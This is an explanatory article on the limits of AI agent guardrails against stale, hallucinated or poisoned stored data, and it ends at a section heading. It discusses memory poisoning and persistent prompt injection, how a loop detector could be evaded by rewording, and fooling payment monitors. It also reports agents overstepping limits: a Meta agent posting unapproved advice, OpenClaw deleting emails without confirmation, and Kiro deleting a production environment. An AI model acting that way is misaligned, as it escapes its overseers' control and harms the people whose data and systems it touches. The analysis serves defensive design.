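# Why agent guardrails can pass while an agent acts on stale, false or poisoned data

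## How agents store facts and how their actions are limited

An AI agent is a language model that plans, calls software tools and reads the results in a loop until it stops or something stops it. Because an agent can spend money and change records without a person watching each step, developers add guardrails, which are runtime controls on what it may do. Common guardrails monitor the agent's behaviour by checking whether it repeats itself, how much it has spent, how many steps it has taken and whether a proposed action breaks one of the organisation's rules.

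An agent can pass all of these tests and still do harm if it acts on a fact that is out of date, made up by a model, or planted by an attacker. The error can also spread if a later run or another system treats what one run wrote down as fact. A separate set of controls therefore applies to the data that agents read and store.

### The loop and its stores

Many agents follow a design called ReAct, short for "reason and act". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes it as a feedback loop. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, usually a tool call with arguments. The program around the model, called the runtime, executes the call and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. An agent that fixes reported software bugs often goes through more than 40 such steps, and one flawed step near the start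 can distort all the later ones.

The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Apart from what it learned in training, it has only the context window, the text that the runtime assembles for each call. Vercel, a cloud hosting company that publishes a toolkit for building agents, notes that every tool result enters this window alongside the developer's instructions, whether it came from a web page, a database row or a file. Unless someone adds a date or source, a price fetched a second ago looks the same as one from last spring.

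Agents also use stores that last longer than the context window. Long-term memory holds entries the agent writes for later use, such as a user's preferences or a conclusion from an earlier task. Document collections are indexed for search, and the runtime pastes the best-matching passages into the window (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Tables hold orders, balances and prices. Logs record earlier runs and become context when an agent reads them, for example to diagnose an outage. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, whatever enters a persistent store comes back later as privileged input.

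*Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* describes Biotrackr, a side project of its author, Velida, in which an agent answers questions about his health data. When he asks about a day's activity, a tool fetches the record and caches it, for five minutes if it is today's and for an hour if it is older. The runtime saves his question, the model's answer and the names of the tools that ran to a database, and discards the raw results. If he reopens the conversation two weeks later, the saved messages go back into the context window. The agent then has the model's earlier account of the data but must fetch the data again to check it. Discarding the raw results gives an attacker fewer places to plant text, but a mistake in an old answer returns with the rest of the conversation.

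Logs differ in how much of a run they preserve. The full record, which Huo and colleagues call the trajectory, includes the reasoning, actions and observations, so an engineer can look up which fact the agent received. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, builds a much smaller log, with one row per turn that records the tokens used, the time taken, a pass mark and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the original task. This log marks every model call that returns as a pass, and the tutorial treats the quality of the answer as a separate concern.

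### Four guardrails and the runaway loop

The counting guardrails work best against runaway loops. An agent makes a call, gets an error and tries again, and each retry sends the whole conversation back to the model. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. If every attempt adds *k* tokens to the context, the *n*th call reads about *nk* tokens, and all *n* calls read about *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. With *k* at 100, ten attempts use 5,500 tokens and a hundred use 505,000. freeCodeCamp gives second-hand accounts of two cases from 2025. In one, a coding agent spent between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. In the other, a group of four agents ran for eleven days and cost $47,000 before anybody noticed.

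**Loop detectors** compare recent actions with one another. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, part of an open-source framework for coding agents, reads the events since the user's last message and can halt the run when any of these patterns appears:

- the same action with the same result, four times;
- the same action ending in an error, three times;
- three messages in a row from the agent with no input from the user and no progress;
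- two action-result pairs that alternate for six cycles;
- repeated errors from an overfull context window.

The detector ignores timestamps and event numbers but compares the tool, the content of the action and the model's accompanying reasoning. Going by this description, an agent that rewords its reasoning each time could avoid detection. Other products use different rules. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* fires on the third identical call in a row. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* is off unless the developer turns it on, and by default it counts two calls as the same only when all their inputs match.

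Such detectors are cheap and predictable. *Safety*, a design document for a set of coding agents, recommends pattern counting over asking a model whether the agent is stuck, because a second model call at each step doubles the cost and a stuck agent is a poor judge of its own state. It acknowledges that the detectors miss an agent that writes slightly different wrong code each time, and one that is "correctly completing the wrong task", since there is no loop to find.

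**Cost caps** add up spending and compare the total with a ceiling. The rule in the freeCodeCamp tutorial runs before each model call and stops the run if it has already used more than 15,000 tokens. A check after the call would come too late to prevent that call's spending. The check counts only finished calls, so a run at 14,000 tokens may make one more large call and exceed the limit. In Vercel's toolkit, a developer can write a similar condition in money by converting the input and output tokens of completed steps into an estimated cost. Tool use needs its own ceiling because a token count leaves out what outside services charge. Vercel also sells a budget per access key that can refresh daily, weekly or monthly, which limits total spending across many small runs that each stay under their own cap.

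**Step limits** check only how many turns an agent has taken. Vercel's toolkit stops an agent after 20 steps by default, as does a wrapper around OpenHands by Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory. The freeCodeCamp tutorial allows five turns and raises an error on the sixth. A step limit stops loops whose calls vary just enough to evade a loop detector, but it also stops legitimate work. The bug-fixing agents that often take more than 40 steps could not finish those runs under a limit of 20, so developers have to raise it, which also lets a runaway loop continue for longer.

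**Business-logic guardrails** check a proposed action against a rule before the runtime carries it out. In Vercel's example of a refund tool, the rule denies the refund and records why if the user is not an administrator. If the amount is above 100, the run pauses until a person approves, and any other refund goes ahead. The rule checks only the user's role and the amount, and the model supplies the amount. It does not look up the order to see whether the customer is owed anything. Technical rules work the same way. The guard in *Safety* matches each shell command against a list of forbidden patterns, such as deleting a database table, and has no override flag that an agent could learn to add.

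Of the four kinds, only this last one can block a harmful act on the first attempt. The other three detect actions that repeat or totals that accumulate, so they miss a single wrong refund. Vercel, which offers step limits, cost caps and approval rules, says that containment governs what an agent can do, not what it reads.

### Stale, hallucinated and poisoned data

A stored fact is *stale* if it was true when recorded but is no longer true when the agent uses it. Suppose Biotrackr's user asks for today's step count at noon, his watch uploads new data at 12:02, and he asks again at 12:04. The cache returns the noon figure, which is stale even though nobody made an error or attacked the system. Velida sets a short expiry for the current day's data because more may still arrive.

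A *hallucinated record* is a false statement that a model produced and that a system then stored as fact. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* describes how one can begin. A timeout cuts short a response from an API (an interface through which programs exchange data), the agent fills the gap with invented values, and the user gets a confident analysis of them. Once the runtime saves that answer to the conversation history, the invented values are stored as fact. *Cascading Context Corruption* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives an example in which an agent wrongly concludes that a service uses REST when it uses GraphQL, a different way of requesting data. The agent's calls then fail or return misleading results, and it interprets these outcomes using the same wrong assumption. If it writes the conclusion to long-term memory, later runs start from it.

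*Poisoned* data is data that an adversary has placed or altered to steer the agent. Cisco researchers found a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) recounts how a routine developer workflow could turn into persistent prompt injection, in which text that the model treats as an instruction stays in place for later use.

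A check for one kind of bad data can miss another. A scan for malicious text finds nothing wrong with an old step count, and a label that names the count's source would still be accurate. Deleting old entries does not remove a figure that a model invented a minute ago.

Data-layer controls act on what the agent reads or stores. A developer can limit a record's age, label its source, check an entry before the agent writes it, or withdraw entries that newer ones have replaced. Some organisations also certify which tables an agent may rely on. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, for example, sits between an agent and its memory store and, according to Help Net Security, runs every read and write through a series of detectors and a written policy. A loop detector in the same system would not check the content of those entries, and would react to them only if they made the agent repeat itself.

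### How OWASP divides the problem

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes lists of the main security risks in software. It released its list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, on December 9, 2025, and credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with helping to write it (OWASP, 2025). Two of the ten entries directly concern stored facts. ASI06, memory and context poisoning, covers the corruption of what an agent remembers or reads. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario stress that the agent's behaviour changes long after the interaction that planted the data. ASI08, cascading failures, covers the chain of faults that an initial fault in any agent or component sets off. The security company Snyk explains in its lesson *Cascading Failures* that a problem confined to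 one compromised agent normally belongs under another entry, such as memory poisoning.

OWASP lists ten mitigations for ASI08, and Velida quotes each one. Most are easy to sort by what they act on, though OWASP does not do so.

| Mitigation for ASI08 | What it asks for | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerance | A design that expects the model, tools and outside sources to be unavailable at times | Execution |
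| Isolation | Sandboxes, minimal permissions, separate networks | Execution |
| Just-in-time tool access | Short-lived credentials and a policy check before each high-impact call | Execution |
| Independent policy enforcement | An outside policy engine between planning and execution | Execution |
| Output validation and human gates | Review of high-risk outputs before they move downstream | Both |
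| Rate limiting and monitoring | A throttle or pause when commands spread fast | Execution |
| Blast-radius guardrails | Quotas, progress caps, circuit breakers | Execution |
| Drift detection | Comparison of decisions with a baseline | Execution |
| Replay testing | A re-run of last week's actions in an isolated copy before any policy expansion | Execution |
| Logging | Tamper-evident logs and a record of where each propagated action came from | Data, after the fact |

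Eight of the ten limit or test behaviour. They suit the cascades Velida mostly has in mind, where a failing service sets off retries. He estimates that a circuit breaker, which makes further calls fail immediately once there have been too many errors, cuts the cost of one such cascade from about two dollars to about a cent.

The two exceptions only partly address bad data. One agent's output is often the next agent's input, so a review gate can check data before it is written, but what it catches depends on what the reviewer looks for. The filter that Velida sketches for Biotrackr searches answers for phrases that sound like a diagnosis or a prescription, so it would pass an invented step count. Lineage records help an investigator trace a bad fact back once the damage is known, but they do not stop an agent from using it.

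OWASP's advice on ASI06 addresses the data more directly. The measures that Velida quotes include scanning new memory entries for malicious or sensitive content, attributing each entry to a source, and keeping an agent's own outputs from flowing automatically back into trusted memory. The first two help against poisoned data, and the last helps against hallucinated records. The guidance pays less attention to stale data. It bases retention time on how sensitive the data is, which does little for outdated data that isn't sensitive, such as a refund policy that changed last week.

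One of the execution measures, fault tolerance, can add to the problem. When a service is down, Biotrackr answers from its cache, which keeps the agent running and prevents a storm of retries. But for as long as the cached copy lasts, the agent gets a figure that nobody has checked against the source.

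## A refund agent that passes every check

An agent can act on a figure nobody has checked even when every service is running normally. The following example and its numbers are invented. An online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. In the spring, the agent read the shop's policy page and stored the entry "return window: 60 days" in its long-term memory. In June, the shop cut the window to 30 days and updated the policy page, but nobody updated the memory entry. A customer now requests a $120 refund 45 days after delivery. Under the current policy, the shop should refuse.

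Refunds are a realistic place for such a mistake. Princeton researchers who measure agent reliability report that the newest models break rules much less often overall, but that incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common violation. A bad stored fact is only one possible cause of these errors.

### One refund and five checks

The agent looks up the order, gets the delivery date from the carrier, searches its memory for the return policy, calls the refund tool, logs the approval and replies to the customer. The refund tool takes the order number, the amount, the number of days since delivery and the length of the return window in days. Before the runtime executes the call, a business rule checks that the number of days since delivery does not exceed the return window.

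| Check | This run | Limit | Result | Depends on the return window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | 6 steps | 12 steps | Pass | No |
| Cost cap | $0.08 | $0.50 | Pass | No |
| Loop detector | No repeated call | No repeated calls | Pass | No |
| Refund limit | $120 | $200 | Pass | No |
| Return-window rule | 45 days | 60 days | Pass | Yes, as supplied by the agent |

Only one of the five checks, the return-window rule, concerns the return policy, and the agent supplies both numbers it compares. The agent supplies 45 and 60, so the check passes because 45 is less than 60. The real window is 30, and the refund would fail if the rule used that number. As written, the rule only confirms that the agent's numbers are consistent with each other.

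Commercial products support similar rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets developers write in plain English that a user called "refund-agent" may process refunds under $500. It then converts the sentence into code that checks the user name and the amount in the call. For the basic kind of policy, AWS lists the tool's input parameters as the only context available to a rule. A return-window rule would therefore have to take the window from the agent's call or use a number entered by a developer. If the developer had entered 30, the rule would have blocked the refund. But that number is another copy of the policy, and if the developer had entered 60 in the spring and forgotten to update it in June, the rule would have approved the same refund.

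Checks on the agent's output would pass too. Vercel describes schema checks, which confirm that a response has the expected structure, and notes that a valid field can still contain a wrong value. It also describes grounding checks, which compare a response with the retrieved text and flag unsupported claims. The agent's reply that the item is within the 60-day window matches the memory entry it retrieved, so a grounding check would not flag it.

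A human reviewer might do better. With the $100 approval threshold in Vercel's sample code, this refund would have waited for a person. That person would refuse it if they remembered the June change, but would approve it if they went by the amount, the 45 days and the 60-day window on the screen. Approval becomes more likely when the reviewer has dozens of similar requests to get through.

### From one refund to 360 supplier claims

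Suppose the shop gets 40 such requests a day, each for $120 and each between day 31 and day 60. The agent pays out 40 × $120 = $4,800 a day that the shop does not owe. The shop caps all refunds at $6,000 a day, and the total stays within that cap as long as valid refunds come to no more than $1,200. If somebody finds the error after nine days, the agent has made 360 wrong refunds worth $43,200. The model calls for a day's wrong refunds cost $3.20 in total, so the cap on model spending does not limit the loss.

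Much of the agent's other work is correct. It correctly refunds customers who ask on day 12 and refuses those who ask on day 70. The false entry changes the outcome only for requests made between day 31 and day 60, so a spot check that includes none of those requests will find no mistakes.

The refund agent records each approval in its log as "approved, within return window". Every night a second agent, the claims agent, reads the log and files claims with the shop's suppliers. In this example, the suppliers have agreed to reimburse part of the price of goods returned under the shop's published policy. The claims agent does not look up the policy, because the log already records that each return qualified. Its own guardrails also pass, because it files one claim per return and the amounts match the log. After nine days it has filed 360 claims that the shop had no right to make.

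Cockroach Labs' *Why Agent Loops Fail in Production* (2026), a post by a database company, describes this mechanism. Each step treats the previous output as ground truth, so an error moves down the chain unnoticed and becomes harder to undo the further it travels. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "seed error" for a small initial mistake that agents pass on and amplify until the whole system fails. The refund case is less severe because the claims agent copies the error without making it worse, but more records now depend on it, and another company has paid out money because of those records.

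Correcting the memory entry stops new wrong refunds but leaves the 360 log lines and the claims unchanged. To reverse those, the shop has to work out which approvals depended on the old entry and then contact the suppliers. Tracing the approvals is much easier if the log recorded what each run had read.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that a local repair, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error, would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. A language model annotated the runs following a written protocol, and the paper reports no human check of its agreement. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the sample doesn't include the harder situation in which money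 has already left the company.

### Three causes, one trace

The shop's entry is stale, but an identical entry could have been hallucinated or poisoned. Suppose the refund window had always been 30 days. An earlier run might have failed to load the policy page, and the model might have made up the 60 days, which the runtime then stored. Or a fraudster who wanted late refunds might have planted the entry. In each case the agent retrieves "60 days", compares 45 with 60 and pays. The steps, the cost, the tool calls and their arguments are the same.

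Let the trace, *t*, be everything about a run that a guardrail can inspect, including the text the agent retrieved. Any guardrail that decides only from the trace is a function *g*(*t*). Suppose the same trace can arise whether the refund window is actually 60 days or 30. Because *g* gives the same answer for the same trace, the guardrail must either allow both the correct refund and the wrong one or block both.

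Randomizing the decision does not help. If the guardrail sends a random 10% of these refunds to an investigator, it catches about four of the 40 wrong refunds a day. When the entry is true, it delays about four of the 40 correct ones. Whenever the traces are identical, a guardrail catches bad refunds at the same rate as it delays good ones. This applies both to a step counter and to a second language model that reads the whole trace.

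In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between what influenced an action and what justified it. They point out that a false memory item can cause an action without justifying it, and that a log of events in order may not show whether memory influenced a tool call. According to them, more detailed logging does not solve this. An engineer generally has to intervene to establish influence, for example by replaying the run with the item changed, and a person or a model has to judge whether evidence supports a claim. If the shop replayed the refund run with 30 in place of 60, the agent would refuse the refund. The replay would show that the entry decided the outcome, but not which number was right.

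### Where the argument fails

A false record often leaves different traces from a true one, although the argument assumes that the traces are identical. In tianpan.co's example, the agent was wrong about which kind of interface a service used, so its calls failed, and a loop detector could catch the retries. If the refund agent's memory had put the item's price at $1,200 instead of $120, the $200 limit would have stopped the payment.

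Agents also report outright tool errors more often than believable wrong values. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Obada Kraishan that injected faults into agents' tools. Agents reported the fault in 91% of trials when a tool returned an outright error, but in only 59% when it returned a believable wrong value. A 60-day return window would also be believable to an agent.

The trace may also contain evidence against the false record. If the order lookup had returned a receipt with the words "returns accepted within 30 days", a model reviewing the run could have compared the receipt with the memory entry. Such evidence seems to be common. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They judged that an independent reviewer could have caught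 74% of the failures by reading the unused evidence. Nobody reran the agents with such a reviewer, though, and a real one might have missed some of that evidence. The runs were also mostly question-answering tasks in which agents consult many sources. An agent that follows a short, fixed path through a refund will probably find fewer contradictions.

Comparing many runs can separate causes that look the same within one run. If the window had always been 30 days and somebody planted the entry in July, the agent would start approving requests between day 31 and day 60 that month, and the drift detection that OWASP recommends might flag the change. In the stale version, the agent approves day-45 requests in July just as it did in May, when it was right to do so, and a baseline drawn from May would make its decisions look normal.

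A source label on the entry could similarly show that the invented figure has no source and that the planted one came from a customer's message, and a rule could then reject both. The stale entry would still pass, because its label correctly names the shop's own policy page. A date on the label would show how old the entry is, but not whether the policy has changed since.

The most direct solution is for the rule to look up the refund window itself. If the refund tool no longer accepted a window from the agent, and the rule read the current value from the shop's policy database, the rule would compare 45 with 30 and block the refund. It would still be an execution-layer guardrail that runs just before the tool call. Only the source of its facts would change, and that source matters more than where the rule runs.

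Some products already support part of this. AWS offers "temporal" policies, which can refer to earlier tool responses. In its example, an agent may transfer money only to an account that matches the response to a balance lookup within the past hour. The shop could require the window in a refund call to match a policy lookup from the past hour. The refund agent relied on memory and made no lookup, so the rule would deny its call. If it had made one, the lookup would have returned 30, which does not match the 60 in its call. The rule still decides from the trace, but it makes the agent look up the actual policy, so the correct refund and the wrong one no longer have the same trace.

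All of this depends on the lookup reaching a current source. If it reads an old cached page, the check repeats the agent's mistake. Cockroach Labs describes a checking loop that grades an agent's work against an outdated standard and keeps approving the wrong behaviour. Wang, Wen and colleagues give the example of a working agent and a reviewing model that agree because both rely on the same stale source.

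### What execution limits still do

None of this makes the spending limits pointless. They limit the loss whatever the cause, including causes that nobody thought of. If the daily cap is *C* and it takes *D* days to find the problem, wrong refunds cannot exceed

*C* × *D*.

For the shop, the bound is $6,000 × 9 = $54,000, somewhat above the actual loss of $43,200. The bound is the same whether the cause is a stale, hallucinated or poisoned entry or an ordinary bug in the refund tool, so the shop doesn't need to know which it has.

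The cap would matter much more if word got around that the shop was paying late refunds and requests rose from 40 a day to 400. The agent would then pay out $48,000 a day without the cap, but only $6,000 with it. The $200 limit on single refunds is a weaker protection, since even 40 refunds at that limit would come to $8,000 a day.

Lowering the cap to $3,000 a day would limit the shop's losses over nine days to $27,000. The agent would also hit the cap on the first day, which would probably lead somebody to investigate long before the ninth. But the cap covers all refunds, so after a busy holiday season it would also block refunds that customers are owed. Vercel advises developers to choose such limits by deciding which failure is easier to explain, then adjust them using data from real use.

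The other way to reduce the bound is to find the problem sooner. If the shop compared the agent's memory with the policy page once a day, *D* would fall to about one and the bound to about $6,000, with no change to the cap. Controls on execution reduce *C*, and controls on data can reduce *D*. Since the bound multiplies the two, reducing either makes the other less critical.

The calculation covers only money that leaves through the refund tool. The supplier claims are unlimited unless they have their own cap. The calculation also assumes that damage arrives in small amounts that the runtime can count. Cockroach Labs mentions an incident in April 2026 in which a single agent action deleted a company's production database and the backups stored with it within seconds. A daily cap would not have helped, because the first action did all the damage. To prevent it, the company would have had to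 withhold permission to delete the data.

### Independent and shared errors

People often estimate an agent's reliability by multiplying the success probabilities of its steps. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds with probability 0.85, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.20. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this calculation to an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, and gets 90.4% for ten steps and 36.6% for a hundred. It states the formula's assumption that errors are statistically independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.

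Real errors often depend on one another. Wang, Wen and colleagues treat the formula as only a baseline, because an agent can recover from a mistake and dependence can push the true figure above or below it. They cite results for the coding agent SWE-agent running on GPT-4, an older model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may exist because failed edits are more common on hard tasks.

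The refund agent has a different kind of dependence, between separate runs. Ten refund decisions could each have a 15% chance of being wrong because of independent errors, or because all ten rely on a single memory entry that has a 15% chance of being false.

| | Independent errors | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong decisions | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.20 | 0.85 |
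| Chance that all ten are wrong | About 6 in a billion | 0.15 |

Independent errors and errors from a shared record have the same average loss, but the risk is very different. Over nine days and 360 requests, independent errors would produce about 54 wrong refunds worth $6,480, and the actual figure would rarely be far from that. If all the requests rely on one record that doesn't change during that time, there is an 85% chance of no loss and a 15% chance of losing $43,200. That also averages $6,480, but a shop that budgets for the average will be unprepared if the record is false.

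Shared errors also weaken the usual remedy of having several agents do the same task and vote. If three agents each err independently 15% of the time, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If all three read the same memory entry, they are wrong together, and the majority is wrong 15% of the time, no better than one agent. Similarly, two checks that each miss 10% of bad refunds will both miss 1% if their misses are independent, but close to 10% if they use the same inputs and fail on the same cases.

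An experiment that Luca Zanolini published in 2026, and that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. It tested AI monitors that approve payments, and every reliable method of fooling them worked through a source of evidence that they shared. At the same level of safety, combining the monitors' verdicts by counting independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

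Shared errors are, however, easier to find and fix than independent ones. If errors are independent and affect 15% of refunds, an auditor who examines ten refunds has a 20% chance of finding no errors, and correcting one does not prevent the next. If the errors come from a false entry in memory, an auditor can find the problem by comparing a single day-45 refund with the current policy page, and changing that entry corrects every later run that reads it. The auditor has to use the policy page because the refund agrees with the agent's memory.

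## Two incidents of March 2026: Amazon's outdated wiki and Meta's wrong advice

In the refund example, an auditor could find the error by opening the shop's current policy page, but at Amazon in March 2026, the company's own page was out of date. Amazon says that one of several outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki. The same month, a Meta employee acted on inaccurate advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum, and exposed sensitive data to colleagues who weren't authorized to see it.

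Both incidents show how wrong information can pass from an AI system into a live system through a person who trusts it. An autonomous agent didn't make the harmful change in either case, and no public record shows which guardrails were running. The incidents therefore can't show that an agent's guardrails passed while it did harm, or how often bad data causes agent failures.

### Amazon's account

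Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. The longest outage the article describes lasted about six hours on Thursday, March 5. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their account information. The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, reviewed the recent failures at a weekly operations meeting.

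After press coverage blamed AI-written code for the outages, Amazon published a reply saying that the outages were unrelated and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from the wiki. None of the outages involved AI-written code, and none involved AWS.

The reply leaves out what the wiki page covered, what the engineer did and which outage followed. The kind of tool is also uncertain. Amazon's published text calls it "an AI tool", but the company statement quoted in Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* (2026) calls it "an agent". It may have been a simple assistant that looks up pages and answers questions. NDTV, citing Business Insider, links one of the outages to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. If Amazon is right that only one outage involved AI, Q was probably the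 tool that used the wiki.

In Amazon's account, the tool gave advice and an engineer followed it. Several retellings go beyond the evidence. Claw Times, a site that covers AI agents, reported that the agent itself read the wiki and made the changes that brought down parts of Amazon's site.

Other retellings blame the wiki for the six-hour outage. The headline of Roytburg's article suggests this, but the article itself doesn't make the connection. Amazon put that outage down to "a software code deployment", as Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports. Kotak Neo, an Indian trading platform, gives a second-hand summary of internal records that lists two major outages:

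- On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost roughly 120,000 orders.
- On March 5, Amazon reportedly lost about 6.3 million orders.

The same summary links one incident partly to Q and another to a change that skipped part of the documentation and approval process. The second fits "a software code deployment" somewhat better than the first, but an engineer can also deploy code after taking bad advice. Amazon did not tie the wiki to either date in its reply.

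Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* (2026) reproduces a viral post claiming that Kiro, another Amazon coding tool, caused the six-hour outage by deleting a production environment. The post confuses the outage with a third incident, which took place at AWS in December 2025 and interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. Kiro did make the harmful change in that incident, after engineers had allowed it to. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, and the published accounts do not mention an outdated document.

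### One outage or a trend

The Financial Times and CNBC described a broader problem at Amazon. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for Treadwell's meeting that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note listed characteristics including a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a lot at once, and "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also listed new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. The note did not identify the incidents the meeting would discuss.

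Roytburg reports that somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and credits the Financial Times with seeing both versions. The HR Digest credits CNBC with reporting the earlier wording. The deletion could mean that Amazon found the claim wrong or embarrassing, but no public evidence shows which.

Amazon calls the reporting inaccurate, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's count of one incident covers about a week of outages, while the trend in the note goes back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon also denies that AI wrote the code, but the note referred to changes that AI assisted. If an engineer takes advice from an AI tool and then makes the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted even though AI wrote none of the code. The wiki incident could be such a case.

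The Financial Times and Amazon disagree more directly about approvals. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, while Amazon says it introduced no new approval rule for engineers who use AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* (2026) describes other, temporary measures that tightened procedures for about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV adds that engineers must document changes to these systems and get two reviews before deploying them. If the requirement applies whether or not an engineer used AI, Amazon could have introduced it and still be right to deny a rule specific to AI.

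### Bad data or poor containment

Amazon says the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI". In its view, an engineering team made a user error, and the company's systems let that error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon is describing a failure of containment, but the outdated wiki page points to a failure of data, because the engineer would probably not have received that advice if the page had been current.

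Both explanations can be true. As in the refund example, the damage depended on somebody making a mistake and on the mistake spreading, so preventing either would have avoided most of it.

There is a good argument for Amazon's emphasis, since the engineer could have read the old page without any AI tool and made the same mistake. Better containment would also limit the damage from typing errors, software bugs and bad advice from a colleague, while an updated wiki page helps only with mistakes that come from that page.

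But "unrelated to AI" probably goes too far. Someone who opens an old wiki page can often see when it was last edited and may notice other outdated details, all of which a short answer from an AI tool can leave out. The word "inferred" also suggests that the tool may have drawn its own conclusion from the page rather than repeated advice written there. If so, the page and the model both contributed to the error, and updating the page might not have been enough to prevent it. Amazon has published neither the page nor the tool's answer, so outsiders can't tell how much of the error came from the page and how much from the model.

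### Meta's forum post

Mann first reported the incident in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* for The Information, a technology news site. A Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent's reply was meant only for that engineer, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). Instead, the agent posted it on the forum without approval. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* (2026) reports that the employee who had asked the question then followed the advice.

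Meta employees had unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports over two hours. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. Roytburg describes Sev 1 as the highest level at Amazon, so the two companies' ratings are not equivalent.

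Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the company also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Employees could still have had access to the data without misusing it.

The accounts differ over how much the agent did. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) emphasizes that the agent acted autonomously. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that it "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", in a statement that Futurism quotes. Clayton is right that the agent did not make the change that exposed the data, but posting on a forum is also an action, and the agent had no approval for it.

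Nobody has explained publicly why the advice was wrong. Futurism attributes the error partly to hallucination but gives no source, and none of the reports mentions stale data. The agent may have read an old document, invented a detail, misunderstood the question, or given advice that would work at most companies but not at Meta. A limit on the age of documents would help only in the first case.

### Where the chains could have broken

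Controls at several points might have prevented or limited each incident. The table is a reconstruction because neither company has published a full technical account.

| Point in the chain | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Withdraw the wiki page, or mark it as due for review | Unclear, because the cause of the error is unknown |
| AI system's answer | Show which page the advice came from and how old it is | Block posts that nobody has approved |
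| Person's decision | Compare the advice with the live system | Ask the team that runs the system |
| Change | Have a reviewer check it against a different source | Require a second approval to widen access to data |
| Spread | Apply the change to a small part of the site first | Raise an alert when many more people can open sensitive data |

The table leaves out loop detectors, step limits and cost caps because they wouldn't catch a single wrong answer, just as they don't catch a single wrong refund. At Amazon, the earliest useful control would have been one on the data. At Meta, it would have been an ordinary execution-layer guardrail that held the agent's post until the engineer approved it.

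The runtime would have to enforce that approval. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) recounts that in February, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting them without confirming. Her instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow. A runtime that withheld the delete command until she clicked a button would have stopped the first deletion.

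Requiring the engineer's approval might still not have caught Meta's bad advice. The engineer had asked the agent for help with the question and may not have known enough to see that the answer was wrong. If it had seemed plausible, the engineer would have approved it, and the employee would have received the same advice with a colleague's endorsement.

Before a change to access rights takes effect, software can compare who can open the data now with who could open it afterwards. A large increase would be suspicious whether the advice behind the change was stale, invented or malicious, so the check would not depend on anyone recognizing bad advice. Privacy Guides reports that an employee told The Information that other security issues had contributed to the incident's severity. Like Amazon, Meta may have needed better ways to limit the damage as well as better advice.

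Amazon's requirement of two reviews adds little if the reviewers consult the same wiki as the engineer. Applying a change to a small part of the site first depends less on what people know, because engineers can reverse the change if they see errors rise. This works only if the fault quickly affects something the company measures.

### What the person in the middle added

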